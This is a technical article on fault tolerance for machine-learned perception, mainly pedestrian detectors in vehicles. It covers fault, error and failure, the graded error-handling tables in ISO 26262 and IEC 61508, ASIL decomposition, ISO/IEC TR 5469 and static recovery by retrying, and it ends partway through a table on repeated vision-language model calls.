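# Fault tolerance for machine-learned perception: graceful degradation, redundant classifiers and error correction

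## What can go wrong in a learned perception component

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering its service when something inside it goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea for computers with unreliable hardware and later extended it to faulty software. Fault tolerance is harder to achieve for machine-learned perception. A model that uses camera images to estimate what lies ahead of a vehicle will sometimes be wrong even when every part of it works as built, so the system around it has to cope with its errors. Such a model is an ML component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

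A camera-based pedestrian detector in a road vehicle is a typical case. It processes images several times a second and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and a confidence score. An emergency-braking function (in a car with a driver) or a motion planner (in an automated vehicle) then acts on the list. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a rule requiring pedestrian emergency braking on all new light vehicles, and it clarified the details that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

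SMIRK is an openly documented system of this kind that runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object on a collision course, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, and if so the car brakes at full force. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

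### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

A false negative, in this case a missed pedestrian, removes the trigger for braking. *HABIT*, a simulation benchmark for driving among pedestrians, includes a formula for the harm that may follow. *HABIT* (2025) gives the probability of a serious injury, level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, as a function of the impact speed v in metres per second:

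P(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288 v))

The formula gives a probability of about 70% at 50 km/h and about 32% at 30 km/h. A late detection is therefore still useful, because braking from 50 to 30 km/h before impact more than halves the probability, while a missed detection brings no reduction. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) makes the same point about mobile robots, where no stopping rule can react to a person the detector misses altogether.

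When a false positive makes a car brake for no reason, the vehicle behind may hit it. In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded an investigation into false emergency braking in an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports that may relate to the defect, including 24 with a crash, 13 with an alleged injury and one with a fatality. The manufacturer stated that most false activations were brief and reduced speed by about five miles per hour. In May 2026, up to 421,078 Hyundai vehicles were recalled because front-camera software could apply the brakes too early (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* attributes this to camera logic tuned conservatively for frontal crashes. Consumer Reports counted four crashes in which another vehicle struck a Hyundai from behind, and four injuries. Both cases concern emergency braking in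 general, not only pedestrian detection.

Developers can trade missed threats against false alarms by moving the threshold at which the car brakes. With its initial settings, the camera-based braking rule in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 simulated front collisions, but also triggered in 29 of 46 runs without a collision. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), a threshold chosen for high recall missed none of 33 staged threats, but also braked in all three sessions without a threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the result is consistent with the first paper's larger sample.

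The severity of a missed detection or a false positive depends largely on the scene. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a case in which a detector missed a vehicle ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding the vehicle by braking alone would have taken at least 10 m/s², close to an emergency stop on dry road, while a gentle lane change of about 0.5 m/s² would have sufficed. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates false positives into badly placed or badly sized boxes near real pedestrians and "ghost detections" with no pedestrian nearby, and treats the ghosts as the most disruptive.

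### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, though everyday language uses the three words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before it produces an error. The automotive functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has a similar chain. As summarised in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a fault is an abnormal condition that can make an element fail, an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end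 of an intended behaviour.

In the pedestrian detector, the fault could be a corrupted network weight. The error is then a confidence score that is too low for a person in plain view, and the failure is that the car does not brake. These terms depend on where the system boundary is drawn, so a wrong list of bounding boxes is a failure of the detector but an error inside the vehicle. Many errors do not lead to a failure, for example when the detector loses a pedestrian in one frame and finds the same person in the next. Fault tolerance aims to keep errors from causing failures. It consists of error detection, which identifies a wrong output or state, and error handling, which responds to it.

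### Three sources of wrong output

Random hardware faults have physical causes and occur at unpredictable times. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of electromagnetic interference that flips a bit in sensor data. One flipped bit in a buffer could make the pedestrian detector miss a person in a single frame. Rerunning the detector on a clean copy of the image would recover the detection, as would running an identical model on a second processor. If the flipped bit is in the stored weights, rerunning the detector does not help until the system reloads or corrects them.

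Systematic faults come from development. Suppose the people who labelled the training images marked no one pushing a bicycle, so the model learned to treat such people as background. Every car with that version then makes the same mistake, and a rerun or an identical copy reproduces it. A race condition, in which two program threads write to the same variable at once, is also a design defect, even though it may appear only occasionally. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that, for this reason, hardware measures such as mean time between failures do not carry over to software or ML components. The remedy is to find and remove the fault, or to add a channel developed by a different team or with a different method or data set.

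A functional insufficiency is a hazardous limit of a component that is working as built. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK to recognise only upright pedestrians, so a person lying on the road falls outside its requirements, even though the hardware is sound and the code has no bug. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) adopts a definition that treats such insufficiencies as inherent to deep neural networks. Running the same model again or adding identical copies of it does not help. A different model may help with the person on the road, but in thick fog, when the image holds too little information, a different sensor or a lower speed is the better remedy.

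Two automotive standards divide these sources between them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current vocabulary of ISO 26262, limits that standard to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which includes random hardware failures and systematic failures. Functional insufficiencies fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Safety analyses can also separate the sources. For example, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) lists insufficient model performance and random hardware failure as separate events in a fault tree for an emergency-braking system.

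The line between a systematic fault and a functional insufficiency is less clear for training data. If the data contain no wheelchair users, the gap is a systematic fault if the data requirements called for them, but looks like a functional insufficiency if nobody thought of them. An assessor should settle which it is, since that affects which standard applies. The team can choose error handling more simply, by asking whether a rerun, an identical copy, a different model or a different sensor would have given the right answer.

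### A training set in place of a specification

Programmed software starts from a specification, and ISO 26262 assumes that developers can verify each design step against it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that an ML component breaks this assumption because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. A training set of labelled examples takes the place of the specification.

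What developers can write is a partial specification, a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treated the detector as a function F that maps an image I to yes or no, and distinguished two kinds of condition:

- Sufficient condition: if I satisfies it, then F(I) = yes. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair, or one whose head is hidden behind a sign, is a pedestrian too, so the condition does not cover everyone.
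- Necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies it. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Plenty of other objects are as well.

Another kind of constraint is an invariant, which says that the answer must stay the same after a given change g to the image, so F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, g might move a person a few pixels to the right.

Simple checks of these conditions help mainly against false positives, which can cause ghost braking, and much less against false negatives, such as a missed pedestrian. A monitor can expose a false positive with a necessary condition, for example by rejecting a "pedestrian" that measures three metres tall. To expose a false negative, the monitor needs a sufficient condition, and to check it, the monitor must first recognise legs, arms and a torso, which are as hard to specify as the pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding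 problem.

The lack of a specification also weakens the usual evidence of safety, as does a model that humans cannot interpret. A typical neural network has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki scored the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this weighting, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still applied without a specification. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 97% of the testing methods still applied, but only 26% of the verification methods did.

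Developers are left largely with measuring the error rate, which they expect to be above zero. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must also miss no pedestrian in more than one image. If misses were independent, a detector exactly at the 7% limit would miss a pedestrian in two or more images in about 4% of sequences, breaking the second requirement. Real misses tend to cluster because a difficult pose or background persists from frame to frame, so a per-image rate is a poor guide to how often the car fails to brake.

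Any such rate also holds only for inputs like the test data. Salay and colleagues note that the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, and that a training set may contain too few dangerous cases because they are rare. Conditions on the road can also drift away from the data over time. SMIRK's figures apply to clear daylight on rural roads, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, so they don't show how it would perform on a city street at night.

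### Integrity levels

How much error is tolerable depends on the risk, which ISO 26262 expresses as an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A, the least stringent, to D. Analysts list the hazards of a function and rate each one, in each driving situation, on three scales: severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E1 (very low probability of being in the situation) to E4 (high), and controllability from C1 (simple for the people involved to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible). A table, reproduced in an NHTSA assessment of automated lane centering, converts the ratings into a level. The level follows the sum of the three class numbers, so 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Each hazard gets the most stringent level found in any situation,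 and the safety requirements that address the hazard get the same level.

For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as severe and barely controllable. If an assessor translated these judgements into S3 and C1 for the missed pedestrian and S3 and C3 for ghost braking, with exposure E4 for both, the missed pedestrian would get ASIL B and ghost braking ASIL D. Without a driver, the missed pedestrian would also get C3 and ASIL D. NHTSA found the same pattern in lane centering, where too little steering was rated ASIL B with an attentive driver and ASIL D at the higher levels of automation, while too much steering was rated ASIL D throughout. The ratings depend partly on judgement. Pavlitska and colleagues rated false obstacles C2 because the driver may be able to regain control.

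### The case for requiring fault tolerance

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that, at a high ASIL, more or better training data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate down to an acceptable level, so the standard must require fault tolerance. Their reason is that the number of distinct situations grows exponentially with the number of features that vary (the "curse of dimensionality"). Ten features of a street scene with five values each make almost ten million combinations, and a data set will hold few or no examples of most of them.

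This argument rests on plausibility, since the paper sets no acceptable error rate and does not show that data cannot reach one. Detectors and data sets have also both improved since. But even if a model had become good enough on rare cases, developers could not confirm it with a test set that contains few of them. A developer might instead narrow the conditions of use until the data cover them, as Borg and colleagues did with SMIRK. They still added a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, but it is meant to prevent ghost braking and does not help with a missed pedestrian. The 2017 argument supports requiring fault tolerance but does not establish that any particular form of it is enough. Salay and colleagues suggested redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, whose disagreement would reveal an error. This works only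 to the extent that the models do not fail on the same inputs.

ISO 26262 lists four families of error handling for software, which its 2011 edition grades by ASIL. Static recovery returns the system to a correct state by a fixed scheme, such as running the detector again or reloading its weights. Graceful degradation gives up some functions or performance to keep the most safety-relevant functions running, as when the car slows down because the detector has become unreliable. Parallel redundancy runs two or more channels, such as two different pedestrian detectors, on the same job in parallel so that one can make up for another's errors. Correcting codes add extra bits or outputs that let the system find and reverse a limited number of errors, such as flipped bits in the stored weights. Salay and Czarnecki judged all four applicable to ML components, but noted that static recovery belongs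 in the software platform that runs the model and that redundancy relies on diversity in the models or their training data.

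## What safety standards ask for at each integrity level

ISO 26262 regulates how engineers develop software more than how often that software may fail. It assumes that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the ASIL sets how much rigour is enough. Part 6, which covers software, specifies this rigour largely through lists of methods. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods, most of them design rules, reviews and tests that prevent faults or find them during development. Only ten deal with the faults that remain, six by detecting errors and four by handling them.

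### The 2011 table in ISO 26262

Table 5 of ISO 26262-6:2011, which Salay and colleagues reproduce, grades the four error-handling methods as follows:

| | Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b | Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c | Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d | Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

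Two plus signs mean the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL, one plus sign means it recommends the method, and "o" means it makes no recommendation for or against. Only two rows change with the ASIL. Graceful degradation moves up a grade at ASIL C, and redundancy rises from no recommendation at ASIL B to the highest grade at ASIL D. For a missed pedestrian, removing the driver can raise the ASIL from B to D, which makes redundancy highly recommended but doesn't change the grade for reloading or rerunning the detector.

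Where a table in the standard numbers its entries 1, 2 and 3, the developer applies all of them as recommended for the ASIL. Entries numbered 1a, 1b and 1c are alternatives. The developer chooses a suitable combination, which may include methods from outside the table, prefers those with the higher grade, and explains why the combination meets the underlying requirement. Salay and colleagues wrote that an ASIL D item would "require" independent parallel redundancy, which is a common summary of the table but goes further than this rule.

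A developer could therefore leave out redundancy at ASIL D, given a good enough rationale. That rationale would be hard to write for the pedestrian detector, because rerunning the detector and slowing the car both depend on some sign that something is wrong, and a detector that misses a person often gives none. A second channel may provide that sign. The rationale would be easier to write for a slow shuttle that stops for any solid object its lidar detects, but the lidar is then effectively a second channel. Salay and colleagues overstate what the 2011 edition strictly requires, but their reading is close to what an assessor would probably expect in practice.

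### The 2018 edition drops the grades

The second edition of the standard, which ISO published in December 2018, no longer contains this table. Both analyses by Salay and his co-authors predate it, so an account that takes its grades from them describes the superseded first edition.

Clause 7.4.12 of ISO 26262-6:2018 makes the choice of safety mechanisms depend on the results of the safety analysis of the software architecture. Its third note lists options for error handling, without grades:

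- Deactivation, which switches a function off to reach or keep a safe state.
- Static recovery.
- Graceful degradation.
- Homogeneous redundancy, which runs the same software more than once and mainly addresses transient or random faults in the hardware.
- Diverse redundancy, which runs different software in each parallel path and mainly addresses systematic faults in the software.
- Correcting codes for data.
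- Access management, which grants or denies access to shared resources that matter for safety.

Deactivation and access management were not in the 2011 table. Dividing redundancy into two kinds is the more useful change for ML components. Running one pedestrian detector on two processors is homogeneous redundancy, which guards against a flipped bit but not against a gap in the training data. A reader of the 2011 row could mistake two identical channels on separate hardware for "independent" ones.

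An assessor can no longer look up which error-handling mechanisms ASIL D calls for. The developer has to show which detector errors could violate a safety goal and which mechanism catches each of them. Part 6 still grades many other methods by ASIL, but not error handling. The drawback is that a thin safety analysis can now lead to thin protection without anyone having to explain why. Under the graded table, the assessor had a default, and the developer had to justify departing from it.

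*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) goes much further, arguing that the scheme of determining an integrity level and then looking up the required measures can hardly be applied to machine learning. Instead, it proposes an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. The researchers presented the idea at a workshop with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards bodies.

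Like the rest of ISO 26262, the analysis under clause 7.4.12 covers only malfunctions, so the developer still has to address functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448.

### The table in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, and developers of machinery and mobile robots often work with it or with its offshoots. Its software part still has a graded table. IEC (2010) describes the techniques in that part as graded against the required systematic capability, which is a scale from 1 to 4 for the confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL. These are the rows of Table A.2 in IEC 61508-3:2010 that bear most directly on error handling:

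| | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Error-detecting codes | R | R | R | HR |
| 3b | Diverse monitor, same computer | – | R | R | – |
| 3c | Diverse monitor, separate computer | – | R | R | HR |
| 3d | Diverse redundancy, same software requirements | – | – | – | R |
| 3e | Diverse redundancy, different software requirements | – | – | R | HR |
| 3f | Backward recovery | R | R | – | NR |
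| 4a | Retry | R | R | – | – |
| 4b | Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| 5 | Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| 6 | Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

HR means that a technique is highly recommended, R is a weaker recommendation, a dash means no recommendation for or against, and NR means that the standard advises against the technique. A developer who leaves out an HR technique or uses an NR one has to record the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. As in ISO 26262, letters mark alternatives, but the rule is looser because one technique from each lettered group is enough if the developer justifies the choice.

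Graceful degradation gets the top grade at the two highest levels in both tables. They differ on recovery. ISO 26262 recommended static recovery at every ASIL in 2011, while IEC 61508 makes no recommendation for retrying above SIL 2 and advises against backward recovery (returning to an earlier saved state) at SIL 4. The IEC 61508 table also includes error-detecting codes but not error-correcting codes.

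Unlike the ISO table, the two rows on diverse redundancy distinguish between systems built from the same requirements and systems built from different ones. Two teams that each train a network to detect pedestrians, using the same labelling rules, work from the same requirements. If the rules overlook people in wheelchairs, both networks may well overlook them too. A camera network that detects pedestrians and a lidar function that detects anything solid in the car's path have different requirements, and this pairing gets the higher grade.

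The SIL also affects how thoroughly the developer has to work. According to the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), the SIL determines how relevant diagnostics, recovery and graceful degradation are. At every SIL, the assessor checks that the developer has written requirements for each mode of operation and for the transitions between modes, which would include the switch to a lower speed when the camera is dirty. The assessor also checks that the developer has analysed common-cause failures and has defences against the credible ones.

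At SIL 3 the guide adds a quantitative check that the requirements are complete, for instance by exhaustively analysing all states or by comparison with a simulation that the developer can show has sufficient coverage. At SIL 4 it adds a formal method, meaning a mathematical specification. A team can write one for the logic that slows the car down but not for the definition of a pedestrian. Developers are therefore least able to supply the expected evidence for perception, the part of the system most likely to be wrong.

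### The entry on artificial intelligence

Engineers disagree about what row 5 forbids. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, applies the row to AI in general, which it says is not recommended above SIL 1, and gives complexity as a main objection. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links the row to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software changes its own structure while running, and treats repeated learning as a case of it. The paper infers that current standards rule out or strongly discourage both this kind of learning and probabilistic behaviour. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

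The wording supports a narrower reading. Part 7 of the standard, which contains no requirements, describes the entry as covering AI-based systems that support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, and whose rules developers might derive "directly from the specifications". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) concludes that the entry concerns AI used to react to a fault in the control system, which would make the system unpredictable when it is already faulty. On this reading, the entry does not cover AI that carries out the control function itself, because that AI is a feature of the system.

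On this reading, row 5 would apply to a network that reconstructs the image after a camera fault, or one that decides which of two failing detectors to trust, but not to the pedestrian detector itself. The mention of rules derived from specifications also suggests that the committee was thinking of rule-based systems rather than networks trained on examples. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, note that Part 7 calls AI a very efficient means of handling faults, although the table neither recommends nor discourages it at SIL 1, and that the standard does not consider the specifics of learning systems. Even on the broad reading, NR is not a ban, because a developer can still argue the case with the assessor. Lundteigen's phrase is therefore too strong a description of the table.

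It more accurately describes what happens when a developer tries to comply with the rest of the standard. Lundteigen lists four properties that IEC 61508-3 expects of safety software and that are difficult to show for an AI system: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. A developer who proves that row 5 does not apply still faces these difficulties.

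Ordinary software behaves deterministically, and the standard relies on careful development to keep its systematic faults negligible. Braband and Schäbe propose that a learned component should instead be predictable in a statistical sense and receive part of the system's budget for random dangerous failures. Showing that the component stays within that budget is difficult. By their estimate, a developer relying on operating experience alone would need 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A million cars driven for an hour a day would take 300 days to reach the higher figure, and retraining the detector would in effect restart the count. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the assessor has to analyse the model itself, which works for the one-parameter classifier in their example but is far harder for a deep network.

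ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, states in an annex that rows 5 and 6 are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. In July 2026, Lundteigen still described the 2010 edition as current, so the NR grades stand for now.

Engineers have changed their minds about a new technology before. Lundteigen recalls that many safety engineers distrusted programmable controllers when they arrived in the 1980s, because relays seemed more transparent, and software was harder to verify and could hide a fault for years. The industry then developed methods to address these concerns and published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. The objections to ML components sound similar, but an important difference is that engineers could check a controller's program against a specification.

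### Splitting an ASIL between two channels

Redundancy can also lower the rigour required of each channel, which ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. In the definition quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach*, the developer assigns redundant safety requirements to elements that have "sufficient independence" and serve the same safety goal, to reduce the ASIL of each element's requirements.

If missing a pedestrian rates ASIL D in a driverless car, the developer can give the task to both a camera-based detector and a separate lidar-based detector, and develop each to ASIL B. The notation for this split is B(D) and B(D). The letter in brackets shows the original level, because some of the work, such as integrating the two channels, remains at ASIL D. The standard also allows a split into C(D) and A(D), or into D(D) and QM(D), where QM is ordinary quality management. If QM counts as 0,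 A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original level.

Each channel has to satisfy the original requirement by itself. This rules out some designs that look redundant. SMIRK, for example, brakes only if its radar and its camera network both respond, so the two sensors are not redundant against a miss. They might be redundant against ghost braking, since either one can prevent it. To decompose the requirement not to miss pedestrians, a developer would have to let each channel trigger the brakes alone, which would cause more false alarms.

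Two channels are sufficiently independent if no single cause can make both fail and a failure of one does not make the other fail. Without evidence of this, both channels keep the original ASIL. According to the standard, duplicating the same software is generally not enough. For learned detectors, independence is the hardest condition to demonstrate, and even two different networks may not be independent enough if they were trained on the same images.

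IEC 61508 has a comparable rule, called synthesis, that lets two sufficiently independent elements together count as one level higher than either does alone. This is more cautious than the step from B to D, although the two scales do not correspond exactly. Both rules concern systematic faults and the rigour of development, not detection accuracy, so two channels at B(D) could meet every process requirement and still miss the same person in heavy snow.

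### A technical report on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, in January 2024. India adopted the text unchanged as a national standard that June, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's stated purpose is to make developers aware of the properties, risk factors and available methods when they use AI in safety functions. A Technical Report is informative and sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. Even so, courts and other outside bodies tend to treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice, as Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024).

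TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along two axes. The usage level describes the role of the AI, from A1, where it takes part in automated decisions of a safety-related system, down to D, where it has no influence on the safety function. The technology class describes how far existing methods reach:

- Class I: the developer can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards do not fully cover it, but the developer can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
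- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

One product can contain components of several classes. The code libraries that execute a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. In an automotive example similar to the pedestrian detector, the report assigns a deep network that interprets camera images to usage level A1 and Class II. The developer then has to establish, among other properties, whether the network is operating within its training domain and what diversity means for deep learning.

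The report considers an architecture that tolerates failures preferable to improving the quality of the AI alone. It describes three options, which a developer may combine. A simpler back-up without AI can take over when a monitor detects trouble, a supervisor can confine the AI to a safe range of actions, or several models can run together with a voter.

An annex comments on the IEC 61508-3 tables row by row and lists most entries as applicable to AI, including retrying, graceful degradation and diverse redundancy. However, the annex covers only Class I elements, and the detector in the report's own example is in Class II, so a favourable comment there does not prove that a technique is sufficient for the trained model.

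Ladkin mainly criticizes how the report describes an AI system. In the passage he quotes, a model holds the knowledge and an algorithm queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. The passage likens the algorithm to a software library with no functional safety role of its own. Ladkin tests this description against adaptive flight control, in which a neural network adjusts the commands to an aircraft's control surfaces. NASA flew such a system on a modified F-15 so that the pilot could keep control after losing some of those surfaces. The learned part of this system issues commands, not predictions, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report does not cover adaptive control.

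His quotations match a draft from June 2022. The published text instead describes a model whose parameters hold most of the application's knowledge, defines "AI model", and omits the draft's sentence that the algorithm has no safety role. This description fits a neural controller better than the draft's did, which weakens his criticism. The criticism still partly applies to systems that keep learning in flight, because the published classification allows only learning completed during development at every usage level from A1 to C. It applies less to the pedestrian detector, because the detector outputs a prediction and its weights normally stay fixed between software updates.

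### Documents that build on the report

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the more specific document for a carmaker. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which it can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. The document connects ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, with ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, so one safety argument can cover both a flipped bit and a pedestrian missed in fog. Under clause 10, the developer selects the AI technology and the architectural and development measures to meet the safety requirements derived for the AI system. This follows the same logic as clause 7.4.12 of ISO 26262-6:2018.

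For other industries, a joint committee of ISO and IEC is turning TR 5469 into ISO/IEC TS 22440, a Technical Specification with requirements, which a Technical Report cannot contain. A Technical Specification needs less consensus than an International Standard. The parts of TS 22440 were at committee stage in April 2026, and Lundteigen described the work as still in progress in July. Until it is published, developers working under IEC 61508 have informative guidance on AI and a normative table that predates deep learning.

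### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require it. The article also does not specify how much redundancy is enough or whether the redundant parts must differ.

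The act as adopted applies these duties from August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need approval under other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The consolidated text of the act gives the dates in force.

Article 15 has little direct effect on cars, because the act exempts products under the EU's vehicle type-approval rules from most of its provisions. Instead, the Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further rules under the type-approval laws. A provision like the article's sentence on redundancy will therefore apply to carmakers only if the Commission writes one into those rules.

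## Static recovery by retrying, rolling back or switching to an alternate

Engineers use four schemes for static recovery, all older than deep learning: recovery blocks, backward recovery, forward recovery and repetition. When a trained model fails to recognise a pedestrian, these schemes help only if they change something that affects the model's output, such as the image or the model itself.

### The four schemes

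Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, described the recovery block in 1975. It combines a primary routine, one or more alternates that do the same job differently, and an acceptance test that checks whether a result is good enough to use. It runs as follows:

1. The system saves its current state.
2. It runs the primary routine and applies the acceptance test to the result.
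3. If the result passes, the system discards the saved state and carries on.
4. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state, runs the next alternate and tests that result.
5. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to the surrounding system, which has to respond in some other way.

For the pedestrian detector, the primary could be the usual network and the alternate a network of a different design, trained on different images. The alternate starts only after the primary has failed, so their running times add up. If the alternate takes 40 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.6 metres in that time. The developer has to reserve that time in every cycle, even if the alternate rarely runs. The alternate can also be a simpler detector, which makes the block a form of graceful degradation.

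Backward recovery restores an earlier saved state. If the detector process crashes, it can restart with the weights and the list of known pedestrians it saved before the crash. But the street has changed since then. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a list that is half a second old places a person standing ahead about 7 metres too far away, so the system has to correct the list for the car's motion or discard it.

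Forward recovery moves the system to a new state that should be correct, without returning to an earlier one. If one frame yields garbled output, the system can estimate each known pedestrian's current position and continue from there. Repetition runs the same routine again, either on the stored image or on the next one from the camera.

### What a retry can cure

A trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image, apart from small rounding differences on some processors. Rerunning it on a stored image therefore corrects only faults that are gone by the second run, such as a flipped bit in a buffer or a deadline missed because another program was using the processor.

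This fits Salay and Czarnecki's view that static recovery belongs in the platform that runs the model. For example, a watchdog can restart a hung network.

Annex A of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, comments that retrying and backward recovery can also make an AI result more robust, because "slight changes in the input vector" introduce a kind of redundancy. This could apply when the retry uses the next video frame or a slightly altered copy of the image. The claim depends on how often a model that was wrong once is wrong again after a small change, and the annex gives no measurements.

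In workshop slides, Machida (2025) defines a measure for this. Suppose a system runs one model on two versions of an input and produces an output only when the answers agree. Let P(E₁) be the probability of an error on the first version, and β the probability of an error on the second version given an error on the first. The probability R that the system avoids a wrong output is then:

R = 1 − β · P(E₁)

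If β is 1, the retry does not help. If the developer instead runs a second model on the same input, α replaces β in the formula, where α is the probability that the second model errs where the first did. Comparing α with β shows whether it is better to use a changed image or a different model for the second run.

An experiment with handwritten digits in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems* (Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc, 2023) supports the annex. It gave a small network each digit twice, the second time with the image shifted up by one pixel, and discarded the result if the answers differed. Between 99.5% and 99.9% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with about 96.8% for a single run. By these figures, at most about 15% of the errors recurred as the same wrong digit.

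That result probably overstates how well the method would work in a pedestrian detector. One pixel is almost 4% of the width of a 28-pixel digit, and the network's test accuracy of 95.9% was low for this data set, so many of its errors may have been close calls. The experiment also discarded every disagreement. A braking system cannot do that, because it still has to decide whether to brake when one run finds a person and the other does not.

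Retrying on a shifted copy of the input also corrects fewer errors when the detector is well designed. Salay and Czarnecki suggest convolutional networks for tasks in which an object's position should not affect the answer, because these networks respond similarly wherever the object appears. The more similar a detector's responses are across positions, the more reliably it repeats its wrong answers on the shifted copy.

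Neighbouring video frames differ by more than a pixel, but the pose or background that caused a miss often persists. If misses were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate, SMIRK's limit, would miss the same person in five consecutive frames in about one of 600,000 sequences. A miss lasting 38 frames, like the one that *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* analysed for a vehicle, would practically never happen. One case can't show how often such long misses occur, but it is hard to reconcile with independence.

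### Repeated calls to vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, allow a more direct test of persistence because they can give different answers to the same image. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, gave three such models 260 tasks, each with a screenshot and an instruction, and asked where to click. They then got a second answer, either by calling the same model again or by calling the cheapest of the other models. An alarm fired if the distance between the two points was more than 1.5% of the image's longer side.

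| Model | Errors caught by a second call | Errors caught by another model | Tasks flagged by a second call | Tasks flagged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% | 4% | 14% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% | 9% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% | 10% | 22% |

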